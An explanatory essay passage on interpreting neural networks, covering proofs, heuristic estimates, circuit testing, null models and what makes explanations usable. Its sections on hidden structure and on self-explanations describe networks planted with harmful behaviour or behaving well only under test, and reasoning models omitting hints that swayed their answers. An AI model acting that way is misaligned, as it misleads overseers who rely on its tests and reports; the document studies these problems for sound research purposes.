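- Part 6 always outputs 0.

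The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do 4 and 5, so its output is always x₂.

| Requirement | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|
| There is at least one part whose removal breaks the circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Removing any single part breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | 2, 4 |
| No smaller circuit works | 1 |

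The circuit made of parts 1, 2 and 3 seems as small as possible when parts are removed one at a time, but parts 2 and 3 can be removed together. Stricter requirements for how small a circuit must be take more work to meet. A search can meet the weakest requirement with relatively few queries to the verifier, while the next may need a number that grows with the square of the number of parts. Even when a circuit meets a stricter requirement, a proof that it agrees with the network does not show that it is the only circuit that does. In this example, part 1 alone and parts 2 and 4 together both match the network perfectly.

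Guarantees are harder to obtain for large language models. Researchers often identify features using a simpler stand-in trained to imitate part of the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses a verifier to compute upper limits on the gap between such stand-ins and the language model GPT-2 when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. These limits are larger in later layers, and not just because the verifier is imprecise, since the largest gaps the researchers actually found also grew.

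Retraining the stand-in for one layer with verification in mind cut the proved limit on the gap by about 90%. But the verifier could guarantee a continued place in the top 20 for only two or three of the original sentence's 20 most active features. Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2 is largely responsible, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. Verifiers also can't yet follow a range of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff construct the range at each layer from examples, and the proof does not cover a sentence whose activity falls outside that range.

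### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, funded the experiment on finding the largest number but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long run. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, this is because a proof must allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with how the network works. Proving that no such interaction matters means proving a lack of structure, which is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although this is the obvious guess.

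ARC's alternative is the heuristic explanation, which gives a best estimate based on the structure people have found so far and assumes there is no more. For example, if 100 errors are each +1 or −1, the estimate is that their sum is about 10 away from zero. If someone then discovers that all the errors have the same sign, the estimate changes to 100 away from zero. A proof that the sum is at most 100 away from zero would be correct in both cases, but much less informative than the estimate if the errors were random.

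ARC also made a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof, but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst about them. ARC reports that its estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds did. This supports the view that the bounds are weak mostly because the proofs allow for worst cases that do not happen. However, the estimates may be too high, whereas the cubic proof guarantees that accuracy is no lower than its bound.

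### Measuring how much an explanation explains

If an explanation is only an estimate, people need another way to tell a good one from a bad one. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures, in bits, how surprising a fact remains once someone has the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit. The total also includes the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning the coincidences a person had to notice to give it. Without this second part, a long list of unexplained facts could pass for a perfect explanation.

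ARC's example is a circuit made of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates. Both halves take the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of inputs.

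| What the explanation mentions | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output might as well be a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs have a surprise of 256 bits.

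An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. It takes 1 bit to specify that the final gate is OR and not AND. Knowing this reduces the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, for a total of 106.25 bits over 256 inputs.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. There are 15 pairs of matching places in the two halves where a NOT gate could go. In the first layer, exactly one place in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both do or neither does. This makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of a final TRUE from 75% to 78.125%. Stating the pattern takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more than that, so by itself the pattern explains almost nothing.

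It becomes valuable once someone notices that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the two patterns together make the bottom half always output the opposite of the top half. One half must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

The last explanation is also a proof, while the two before it only make the result less surprising. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and adding its opposite, so there is probably no better explanation. If a circuit is too large to check completely, someone could look for the best explanation of the outputs seen in tests, then use it to estimate the circuit's outputs on other inputs.

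### Estimates for trained and untrained networks

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of tiny trained networks as test cases. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes one with 10 weights that takes two random numbers and gives the position of the smaller. From the weights, ARC estimated that the network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. The explanation has a surprise of around 40 bits. Of these, 18 come from checks such as whether a weight is positive, and 22 from finding that, in each of two pairs of quantities, the two are equal to within about one part in 2,000. ARC considers this a full understanding because training probably had to select the weights about that precisely.

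The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Another has 432 weights and finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of this second network's 16 units do. These units track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out a particular number. But ARC could not turn this into a good estimate of the network's accuracy, and would consider matching the efficiency of random testing a major breakthrough.

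Matching random testing has become ARC's main goal. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much larger than the network, that allows an estimate of its average output at least as accurate as random testing with the same amount of computation. The estimate must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose the known structure suggests that a network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. A statistician would guess an average close to 1. ARC's method would include those 100 outputs in the average but keep 0 as its estimate for all other inputs until someone found a structural reason to change it.

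ARC wants to detect failures that never show up in tests. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to happen together, each with a chance of one in a million. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take around 10¹⁸ random tests, but estimating the three separate chances would take only about three million.

ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, which may be as large as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm will use them to calculate the estimate. Relying on one would be like relying on a machine-checked proof that nobody has read, but without a kernel to check each step. ARC also allows an explanation to include claims that the algorithm can't verify. It argues that people can trust the results without checking each claim if the method for producing explanations during training is accurate on average.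 The case for trust therefore depends on the method's record or on a proof about the method, and ARC does not yet have either for realistic trained networks.

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple network with random weights without running the network. From layer to layer, the algorithm tracks averages, variances and more complicated measures of how the units vary together, whereas interval methods track a range. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In some cases it also estimated, to within 30%, the probability of events 100 times too rare to measure with a similar amount of testing.

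However, a network with random weights has not learned anything. Training creates particular patterns that the algorithm's summary may leave out, and ARC expects to need extra information about which patterns to track. ARC's methods also stop beating random testing as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests. The two organisations launched a public contest in 2026 to improve the methods, and ARC announced at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

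### When someone has hidden the structure

We can reasonably assume that the digits of π have no hidden pattern, because nobody arranged them to deceive anyone. The same assumption is riskier for a trained network, because a developer or an attacker may have planted a harmful behaviour, or training may have produced a network that behaves well only during testing.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If we assume they are independent, we estimate the chance of catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁸. But if someone has trained the network so that the three always happen together, the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times higher, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. A proof would avoid this mistake, because independence would itself have to be proved. Without that, the proof could show only that the chance of all three is at most the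 chance of any one of them, or one in a million, which is correct whether or not anyone has tampered with the network.

Searching harder for structure may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. A researcher at ARC, writing in a personal capacity, accepts that analysing a finished network whose weights had been scrambled this way would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

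That would help a developer who controls the training, but not someone who downloads a finished model or a regulator who suspects the developer has falsified the record. ARC also doesn't yet know how to do it. The same researcher says the group has no fully understood, non-trivial example of finding and using such structure, and would see continued failure to produce one as a serious warning sign.

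A proof would probably not reveal what someone had hidden in a scrambled network either. It would likely give a bound so weak that it rules out almost no behavior. But the person who asked for the guarantee would at least know they did not have one, whereas a heuristic estimate for the same network could be precise and reassuring but wrong.

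## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the network?

A mistaken explanation can weaken a compact proof but cannot make it false. Most explanations of networks come without a proof, so people have to test them by experiment, changing something inside the network and checking whether it responds as it would if the explanation were right. These tests are better at showing that an explanation is wrong than that it is right, because several conflicting explanations of one network often pass, and some methods find plausible explanations even in networks that have learned nothing.

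### Same outputs or same steps

Suppose a network has learned to tell whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. Programmers call this task XOR, and there is more than one way to do it:

- **Recipe 1:** Check whether at least one input is 1, then check whether both are. Answer 1 if the first check succeeds and the second fails.
- **Recipe 2:** Check whether only the first input is 1, then check whether only the second is. Answer 1 if either check succeeds.

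Both recipes give the same outputs as the network, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match the network's, layer by layer. If both inputs are 1, both checks in recipe 1 succeed and both checks in recipe 2 fail, so a researcher who can read the network's internal values can use this case to tell the recipes apart.

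This matters most for untested inputs. An explanation that reproduces a chatbot's answers to a few thousand texts may fail on other texts if the network reaches those answers differently from how the explanation says it does.

It is easy to find an explanation that matches the network perfectly if the explanation need not be simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a full record of the network's calculation on one input is always available, and is even a formal proof of the network's output for that input. But the record is usually too long for anyone to learn much from.

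Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a well-trained network contains a single true explanation, in terms of the structures it learned. They adapt the argument that a scientific theory's accurate new predictions would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth. Likewise, if an explanation correctly predicts a network's internal values at every layer, including after someone has altered them, it is probably close to the truth. The argument works only if false explanations would usually fail these tests, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the tests people run in practice may be much too weak.

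### Changing a part and watching the result

The usual test is activation patching. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used it on language models that were doing a copying task. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. It should continue with the sixth word. The test takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model this text and records its internal values.
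2. In the corrupt run, random words replace the five repeated ones, so the model has no repetition to go by. The researcher records the values again.
3. In the patched run, the model gets the clean text, but the researcher overwrites the output of one part with its value from the corrupt run.

Suppose a researcher thinks this part detects the repetition. If the researcher is right, and no other part does the same job, the model should fail to produce the sixth word in the patched run. The researcher can also do the reverse and put the clean value into the corrupt run. If the copying comes back, that one value is enough to restore it. A program can repeat the test for every connection between parts and delete each one whose replacement barely changes the output, leaving the connections that make up the circuit.

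This test can mislead when one part of a network backs up another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a small example in which the input X is 0 or 1, parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Removing A doesn't change the output, because B still copies X, so a researcher might conclude that A plays no role. The table compares three explanations under different tests.

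| Explanation | Set every part it leaves out to 0 | With X = 0, force A to 1 | With X = 0, force B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network uses only A | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The network uses only B | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The network uses both | Passes | Passes | Passes |

All three explanations pass the first test, which is a common way to judge a circuit. A researcher who then prefers the smallest circuit will reject the correct explanation and have no basis for choosing between the other two. Forcing A and B to 1, one at a time, shows which explanation is correct. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations.

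### What to put in place of a removed part

To remove a part from a running network, a researcher must replace its output with some other value. Common choices are zero, the part's average output, and its output on a different input. The result can depend entirely on this choice.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. He picked the twelve neurons (individual units of the network) that seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while setting twelve random neurons to zero made almost no difference. Zeroing the chosen twelve had a similar effect on ten new questions. By the usual standards, he had found the neurons that the model uses to answer questions about capitals.

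But when he gave the neurons their values from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. Those values were nearly the same for every question, typically about 2.5 in size and varying by about 0.1. The model depends on that steady signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries anything about Paris or Stockholm. Setting the neurons to zero shows that the model depends on them, and swapping in values from other questions shows whether they carry information about this one.

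Researchers testing a circuit also have to decide how much of the network to leave running. Some tests keep every connection from a part of the network if the circuit contains any one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections.

### More than 45,000 explanations of one small network

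Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) how many explanations can pass such tests perfectly. They trained a network on XOR. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that got every answer right on their own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the neuron's values. There were about 536 readings per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in all. They also started with two recipes for XOR and looked for neurons whose values behaved like each recipe's intermediate steps, even when those values were overwritten. Both recipes fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

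A made-up neuron shows how one set of values can support conflicting readings. Suppose its value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If a researcher counts every value above 0.5 as "true", the neuron is an OR gate. If the cut-off is 1.5, it is an AND gate. Both readings fit every input, but both leave out the fact that the neuron adds its inputs, which a better description would include. So some of the conflicts may come from describing a neuron with many possible values as if it had only two.

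When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading, and choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

These counts are a poor guide to larger systems. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a false explanation has few chances to fail. A language model can be tested on endless new texts, any of which might expose a false explanation, but it also has vastly more parts from which to build an explanation. Researchers have to study language models themselves to find out which of these differences matters more.

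### Different circuits in language models

Much of this research uses sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Anna", not "Tom". In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for two circuits that do this task, and penalised the second search for reusing connections from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. When the researchers set all other connections to zero, each circuit produced the right name every time. They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways for the model to do the task, and that nobody should call it *the* mechanism.

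Their results support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. When they removed the first circuit and left the rest of the network running, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the second circuit was still in place. The second circuit may have depended on the 96 shared connections, or the rest of the network may have interfered with it. Either way, a circuit that works in isolation is not necessarily the one the model relies on in normal use. The search selected about 1,200 of some 32,500 connections, which gave it enough freedom to assemble a working circuit from parts the model normally uses differently.

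Circuits can also look different and do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. Circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits differed in ways that suggested the models handled rare words separately. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the word groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small networks that switched between two methods, and their tests detected the difference. The tests would therefore probably have detected a large difference in how the language models treat rare words, though they could have missed very small ones.

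Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variation to the search. When several connections can do the same job, the program keeps some and deletes others, and small changes in the input can change which ones it keeps. They suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

### How far two analysts might disagree

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts who used circuits to do this would write the same thing. He searched for circuits in GPT-2 on the same task about names, using 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published work. The settings included how to replace removed parts, how to measure the damage and which sentences to use. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the work happens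 mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it involves few or many parts.

Just under half of the combinations, 7,561, produced a circuit. The resulting statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, accounting for 41.1% of the circuits, was that the work happens in early layers and involves many parts. The second most common, accounting for 28.5%, was that it happens in late layers and involves few parts. Standardising the most influential setting, the measure of damage, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

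Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed about which layers perform the computation, versus 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. So the search finds real structure in the network, but analysts would still often contradict each other.

But not all of these circuits were good explanations. A third had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits chose the right name about 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Two analysts who reported such circuits would disagree because neither had explained the behaviour. The largest circuits were about 95% accurate and all led to the same statement, but this agreement means little because random circuits of that size also lead to a single statement. The circuits in between are the most informative, and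 they often led to different statements.

Mahale argues that the circuits do not all carry out one computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying. Two circuits were right about the same sentences hardly more often than chance would predict, given how accurate each was. This is unsurprising for circuits that guess. It could also happen with accurate circuits that get most answers in the same way but make their few mistakes on different sentences. Mahale's study covers one model and one task, so it leaves open whether the copying result is typical.

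### Several groups of neurons that change one answer

Yavuz's second experiment was about how to interpret a demonstration by the company Goodfire. Goodfire asked a language model a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons must be removed to produce such an effect, and whether removing different ones could also produce it. His computer could not run Goodfire's model, so he used three smaller ones and chose the neurons himself.

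One of Yavuz's questions was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer it, a model has to identify Simba as the main character and then Scar as his father's killer. Yavuz set twelve neurons to the values they had when the model read a question about who the main character is. This made the answer begin with the intermediate step, such as Simba, for 9 of 11 such questions in two of the models and for 8 of 10 in the third. Twelve random neurons never had this effect.

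He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve neurons. A few neurons were often enough to tip the model's scores towards the intermediate step, and for many questions two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. Among questions where the whole group changed the outcome, such pairs existed for 3 out of 10 in one model, 7 out of 10 in another and 7 out of 8 in the third. They were more common when the model's confidence in its answer had been low.

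The neurons' effects mostly added up, like votes, which is a reason to doubt that the model has two separate mechanisms for such a question. Suppose a committee of twelve passes a motion by 7 votes to 5. Any two of the seven could have defeated it by switching sides, so several pairs with no members in common could have changed the result. If the vote is 11 to 1, six people have to switch, and any two groups of six among the eleven must share a member. This would account for the pattern that Yavuz saw in confident and unsure models. The committee has only one procedure, counting votes, and saying that any two particular members decided the result explains it poorly.

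### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and analysed the scan by the standard methods of the time. The analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. This happened because a scan measures activity at thousands of points. If each point has a 5% chance of showing a false connection, 1,000 points will produce about 50 of them.

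*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks. An early case concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced classifiers' trained weights with random ones and found that some maps still looked plausible. A map that looks much the same whatever the weights are can't explain what the network has learned. Jacovi and Miller use the same logic to test whether trust is warranted, by checking whether it would change if the system got worse.

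More recent methods have the same weakness. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some fact, such as whether a film review is positive, off a network's internal values. Probes do better than chance even on networks with random weights, because the internal values still contain the words of the review in scrambled form, and the probe can learn to use them. Researchers who conclude from a probe's success that the network has computed the fact may therefore be wrong.

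The remedy is to compare the result with a null model, a network that cannot contain the thing the researcher claims to have found. One way is to keep the network's design, randomise its weights many times and apply the same method to each version. Let B be the number of random versions, and k the number of them on which the method scores at least as well as it did on the trained network. The p-value, which is small when luck is an unlikely explanation, is

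p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

With 100 random versions, none of which match the trained network, p is 1/101, or just under 1%. *The Dead Salmons* applies this test to probes on two trained language models, BERT and Pythia:

| What the probe reads | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer does clearly better than guessing | No layer does significantly better |
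| Whether a word is a noun, verb and so on (BERT) | Does better than always giving the most common answer | Only the middle layers do significantly better |
| Where a place is on the map (Pythia) | Does far better than guessing | The last layers do significantly better |

For the places, the random versions kept the trained lists of numbers that stand for words and randomised only the later layers, so the comparison isolates what the later layers add. Those lists alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. A different null model would change what the comparison measures, so researchers need to say which one they used.

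A null model can expose a method that finds patterns everywhere, but it cannot show which of several explanations is right when all of them do better than random. In the example with parts A and B, "the network uses only A" would easily do better than random. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends that researchers also report how uncertain an explanation is. They can repeat the analysis with other data and settings to see how much the result changes, and if several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. Reporting uncertainty would have made little difference at first for Yavuz's twelve neurons, because their effect was steady from question to question, and it was a better choice of replacement value that exposed them.

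### When a model explains itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text as an explanation, but it is also an output of the network, and training may not have made it accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that models do not reliably describe the process behind their answers.

Researchers can use hints to test a model's account of its own reasoning. They ask the model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, a complete account of its reasoning would mention the hint. In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen found that models trained to reason at length often leave it out. *Lie to Me* (2026) quotes their finding that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the hint only 39% of the time.

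*Lie to Me* reports higher rates than the 2025 study, but they depend heavily on which automatic marker is used. One marker classed 69.7% of the models' accounts as faithful, and another classed 82.6%. The gap reached 43 percentage points for hints that encourage a model to agree with the user. The tests also used different questions and hints from the 2025 study, so the higher rates do not show that models' accounts have become more faithful.

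The models acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers, and several almost never mentioned them in their answers. Someone who reads only the answer would therefore learn less about what influenced it than someone who also reads the reasoning.

If a model's account of its reasoning omits a hint that changed its answer, the account is incomplete. Mentioning the hint is much weaker evidence that the account is true, because the rest of it may still have little to do with what the network computed. Researchers can also use the intervention test on a step that the answer supposedly depends on. They alter that step in the written reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the step was probably not needed, though the model may also have corrected the alteration.

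### When more than one explanation is a problem

Two explanations can both be true if they describe the network at different levels. For example, "The network pays most attention to the largest number" is compatible with an account of how its matrices produce those attention scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that a network need not have one true division into parts, and that lower levels are no more real than higher ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that one circuit can have several interpretations at different levels, and regards this as a drawback it must accept to compare interpretations at all. But if researchers could choose any level, any two networks with the same outputs would count as working in the same way.

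This reply does not cover everything that Méloux and colleagues found, because they deliberately compared explanations at the same level and with the same purpose. Some of those explanations may still be compatible. In the example with two copies of the input, "the network uses A" and "the network uses B" are both true, but adding "only" to either would make it false. If one analyst reports that early layers contribute most to the output and another reports that late layers do, however, at least one is wrong or their methods measure different things.

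A more practical reply is that an explanation has to be useful but doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. An engineer can safely use either. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's answers can use recipe 1 or recipe 2, regardless of which one the network follows.

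The engineer is safe because the two formulations agree about everything the engineer relies on. This suggests a similar test for networks, which is to find the explanations that fit the evidence and check whether they agree on the point at issue. Suppose two explanations of a bank's loan-scoring system fit all past decisions. In one, the system uses income, and in the other it uses postcode, which correlates closely with income in the bank's records. Either explanation is good enough to predict the scores of similar applicants. But they disagree about a well-paid applicant from a poor district, so neither warrants trust that the system will treat that applicant fairly. The bank can settle the question by changing only the postcode on some applications and checking whether the scores change.

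Disagreement matters even more to someone who wants to change the network. If A and B can each trigger a harmful behaviour, an engineer who believes that only A does will remove A, and the behaviour will continue. A monitor that watches only A will miss cases in which B acts alone. Besides a correct account of what A does, the engineer needs evidence that no other part can trigger the behaviour without A.

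## What must an explanation be like for a person to reason with it?

A person can reason with an explanation if they can use it to work out something they haven't been told, such as how the network would treat a different input, and if they can find out when the explanation is wrong. Faithfulness to the network is not enough, because the most faithful explanation possible is a complete record of the network's arithmetic, and readers can do almost nothing with that.

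### A perfect record that nobody can use

For a network that uses each of its million weights once, this record, or computational trace, contains a million multiplications for a single input. Following one per second without sleep would take a person more than eleven days. They would then know the network's answer to that input, which they could have found by running the network, and they would have to start again for the next input.

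A trace is a formal proof, but it gives a reader less than an unreadable mathematical proof does. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state and covers infinitely many cases, so if it were proved, people could use the theorem without reading the proof. A trace proves only that one input leads to one output. An explanation is useful for the account it gives, so a reader who cannot understand that account gains very little.

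*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on how people explain things to one another. It distinguishes explaining something from showing someone the chain of causes behind it. A person might build an explanation from that chain, but Miller thinks a lay user could not do this for most AI models.

### Explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science to ask what makes one explanation better than another. They list "explanatory virtues", properties that are signs of truth. These are the main ones:

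| Virtue | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the known observations probable |
| Precision | It rules out much that might have happened |
| Co-explanation | It makes the observations more probable together than they would be separately |
| Consistency | It does not contradict itself |
| Simplicity | It is short, or assumes few things |
| Fruitfulness | It makes new observations probable, including ones nobody had when devising it |
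| Falsifiability | Some observation could contradict it |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes make it worse |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles |

Most of these have a mathematical definition. Co-explanation is the logarithm of the probability that the explanation gives to all the observations together, divided by the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose a network answers "yes" to two questions, and the explanation is that a single part determines both answers, making them both "yes" or both "no" with equal probability. Each "yes" then has a probability of 1/2, and so does the pair, whereas two independent answers would both be "yes" with a probability of 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the co-explanation is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

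An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the explanation gives the observations, minus the number of bits needed to state the explanation. For example, adding an exception that makes the observations 16 times more probable but takes 10 bits to state raises the first term by 4 and the second by 10, so it lowers the score by 6.

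*Evaluating Explanations* borrows an example about the seasons from the physicist David Deutsch. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" fits any weather, so nothing could refute it. In another Greek myth, the goddess Demeter makes the world cold each year while her daughter is away. This falsely implies that winter comes everywhere at once. A storyteller could also replace the characters without changing the prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains why the north and south have opposite seasons, and changing that explanation would change what it predicts.

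By these standards, the trace is accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable. But it is extremely complex, predicts nothing new and treats every input separately. It is also easy to vary, because slightly changing one weight usually doesn't affect the network's performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues, and the trace has none of them.

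They rate circuits well for giving a causal account that experiments can refute. But researchers mostly study circuits one at a time and have few general laws about which circuits a network will contain.

Sparse autoencoders have a different weakness, which is that their explanations can be easy to vary. A sparse autoencoder works like a crosscoder, but it describes the activity at only one point in the network, using a few features from a long list. If the description fits poorly, researchers can lengthen the list or use more features. Counting the features used does not prevent this, because the count doesn't reflect the length of the list. Picking three features from a list of 1,000 takes about 30 bits, while picking two from a list of a million takes about 40. Measuring simplicity in bits therefore gives researchers a reason to keep the list short.

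An explanation can have several virtues and still be bad. Conspiracy theories score well on co-explanation because they connect many odd facts, but they need a lot of complexity to do it. A true explanation may also be useless to a particular reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader has and what they want to do with it.

### One rule for 10,000 loans

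Suppose a bank uses a network to approve or refuse loans. An analyst's one-line explanation is that the network approves a loan if the yearly repayments are at most a third of the applicant's income. The analyst compares this rule with the network's decisions on 10,000 past applications.

| Applicants | Number | Rule matches the network | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 600 | 360 | 60% |
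| Everyone else | 9,400 | 9,340 | 99.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,700 | 97% |

The overall figure of 97% is correct but misleading, because self-employed people make up 6% of the applicants and account for 80% of the rule's errors. Real explanations can have the same fault. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports that simple models built to explain more complex ones often matched them less well for disadvantaged groups than on average, by up to 21%. Balancing the groups while building the explanation narrowed but did not close the gap.

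Suppose the analyst then notices that the network refuses most self-employed applicants whose accounts cover less than two years. With this condition added, the rule matches 582 of the 600 self-employed cases, and 99.2% of all cases. The new rule is longer, but people can reason with it much more safely. It has, or could easily have, six properties that an explanation needs:

| Property | A test | A way to fail |
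|---|---|---|
| Parts that people can check separately | Change only what one part mentions, and run the network | Two parts are wrong in ways that cancel out |
| Concepts the reader has or can learn | Ask the reader to sort new cases by the concept | A familiar word stands for something unfamiliar |
| Predictions about changed inputs | Have the reader predict the effect of a change, then run the network | The explanation mentions something that only accompanies the real cause |
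| A stated scope and error rate | Count the errors in each group that matters | A good average hides a bad group |
| A length the reader can hold in mind | Take the text away and ask the reader to apply it | The reader remembers the rule but forgets its exceptions |
| Claims that could turn out false | Write down beforehand which result would refute it | Every result fits |

Separate parts matter because a reader who finds a wrong prediction needs to know what to correct. An analyst can test a condition on account length by changing only that length for some applicants. A formula such as "three times declared income minus twice taxed income" is much harder to check in this way. If the two incomes were equal in every past application, the formula would always equal declared income, and nobody could tell from the records whether either weight was right. But for an applicant with a declared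 income of 30,000 and a taxed income of 40,000, the formula gives 10,000, while declared income alone would give 30,000.

The reader also needs claims that could turn out false, because a prediction has to rule something out. "The network considers all the relevant information" is compatible with any decision, so an applicant can't use it to predict one.

### Explaining a contrast

People rarely want all the causes of an event. According to Miller, they ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without mentioning the alternative, which philosophers call the foil. The right answer depends on the foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty." Thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

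An explanation of why one thing happened instead of another can usually be shorter than a complete explanation. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", it is enough to point out that the animal has six legs, without mentioning its eyes or wings. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's general rule that the answer should name a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative.

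Suppose Ana is self-employed, earns 36,000 a year, would have to repay 9,000 a year and has 14 months of accounts. The network refuses her application. Her neighbour, an employee with the same income and repayments, gets a loan.

| Ana's question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did it refuse me rather than approve me? | Your accounts cover less than two years |
| Why did it refuse me but approve my neighbour? | The condition about accounts applies only to self-employed people |
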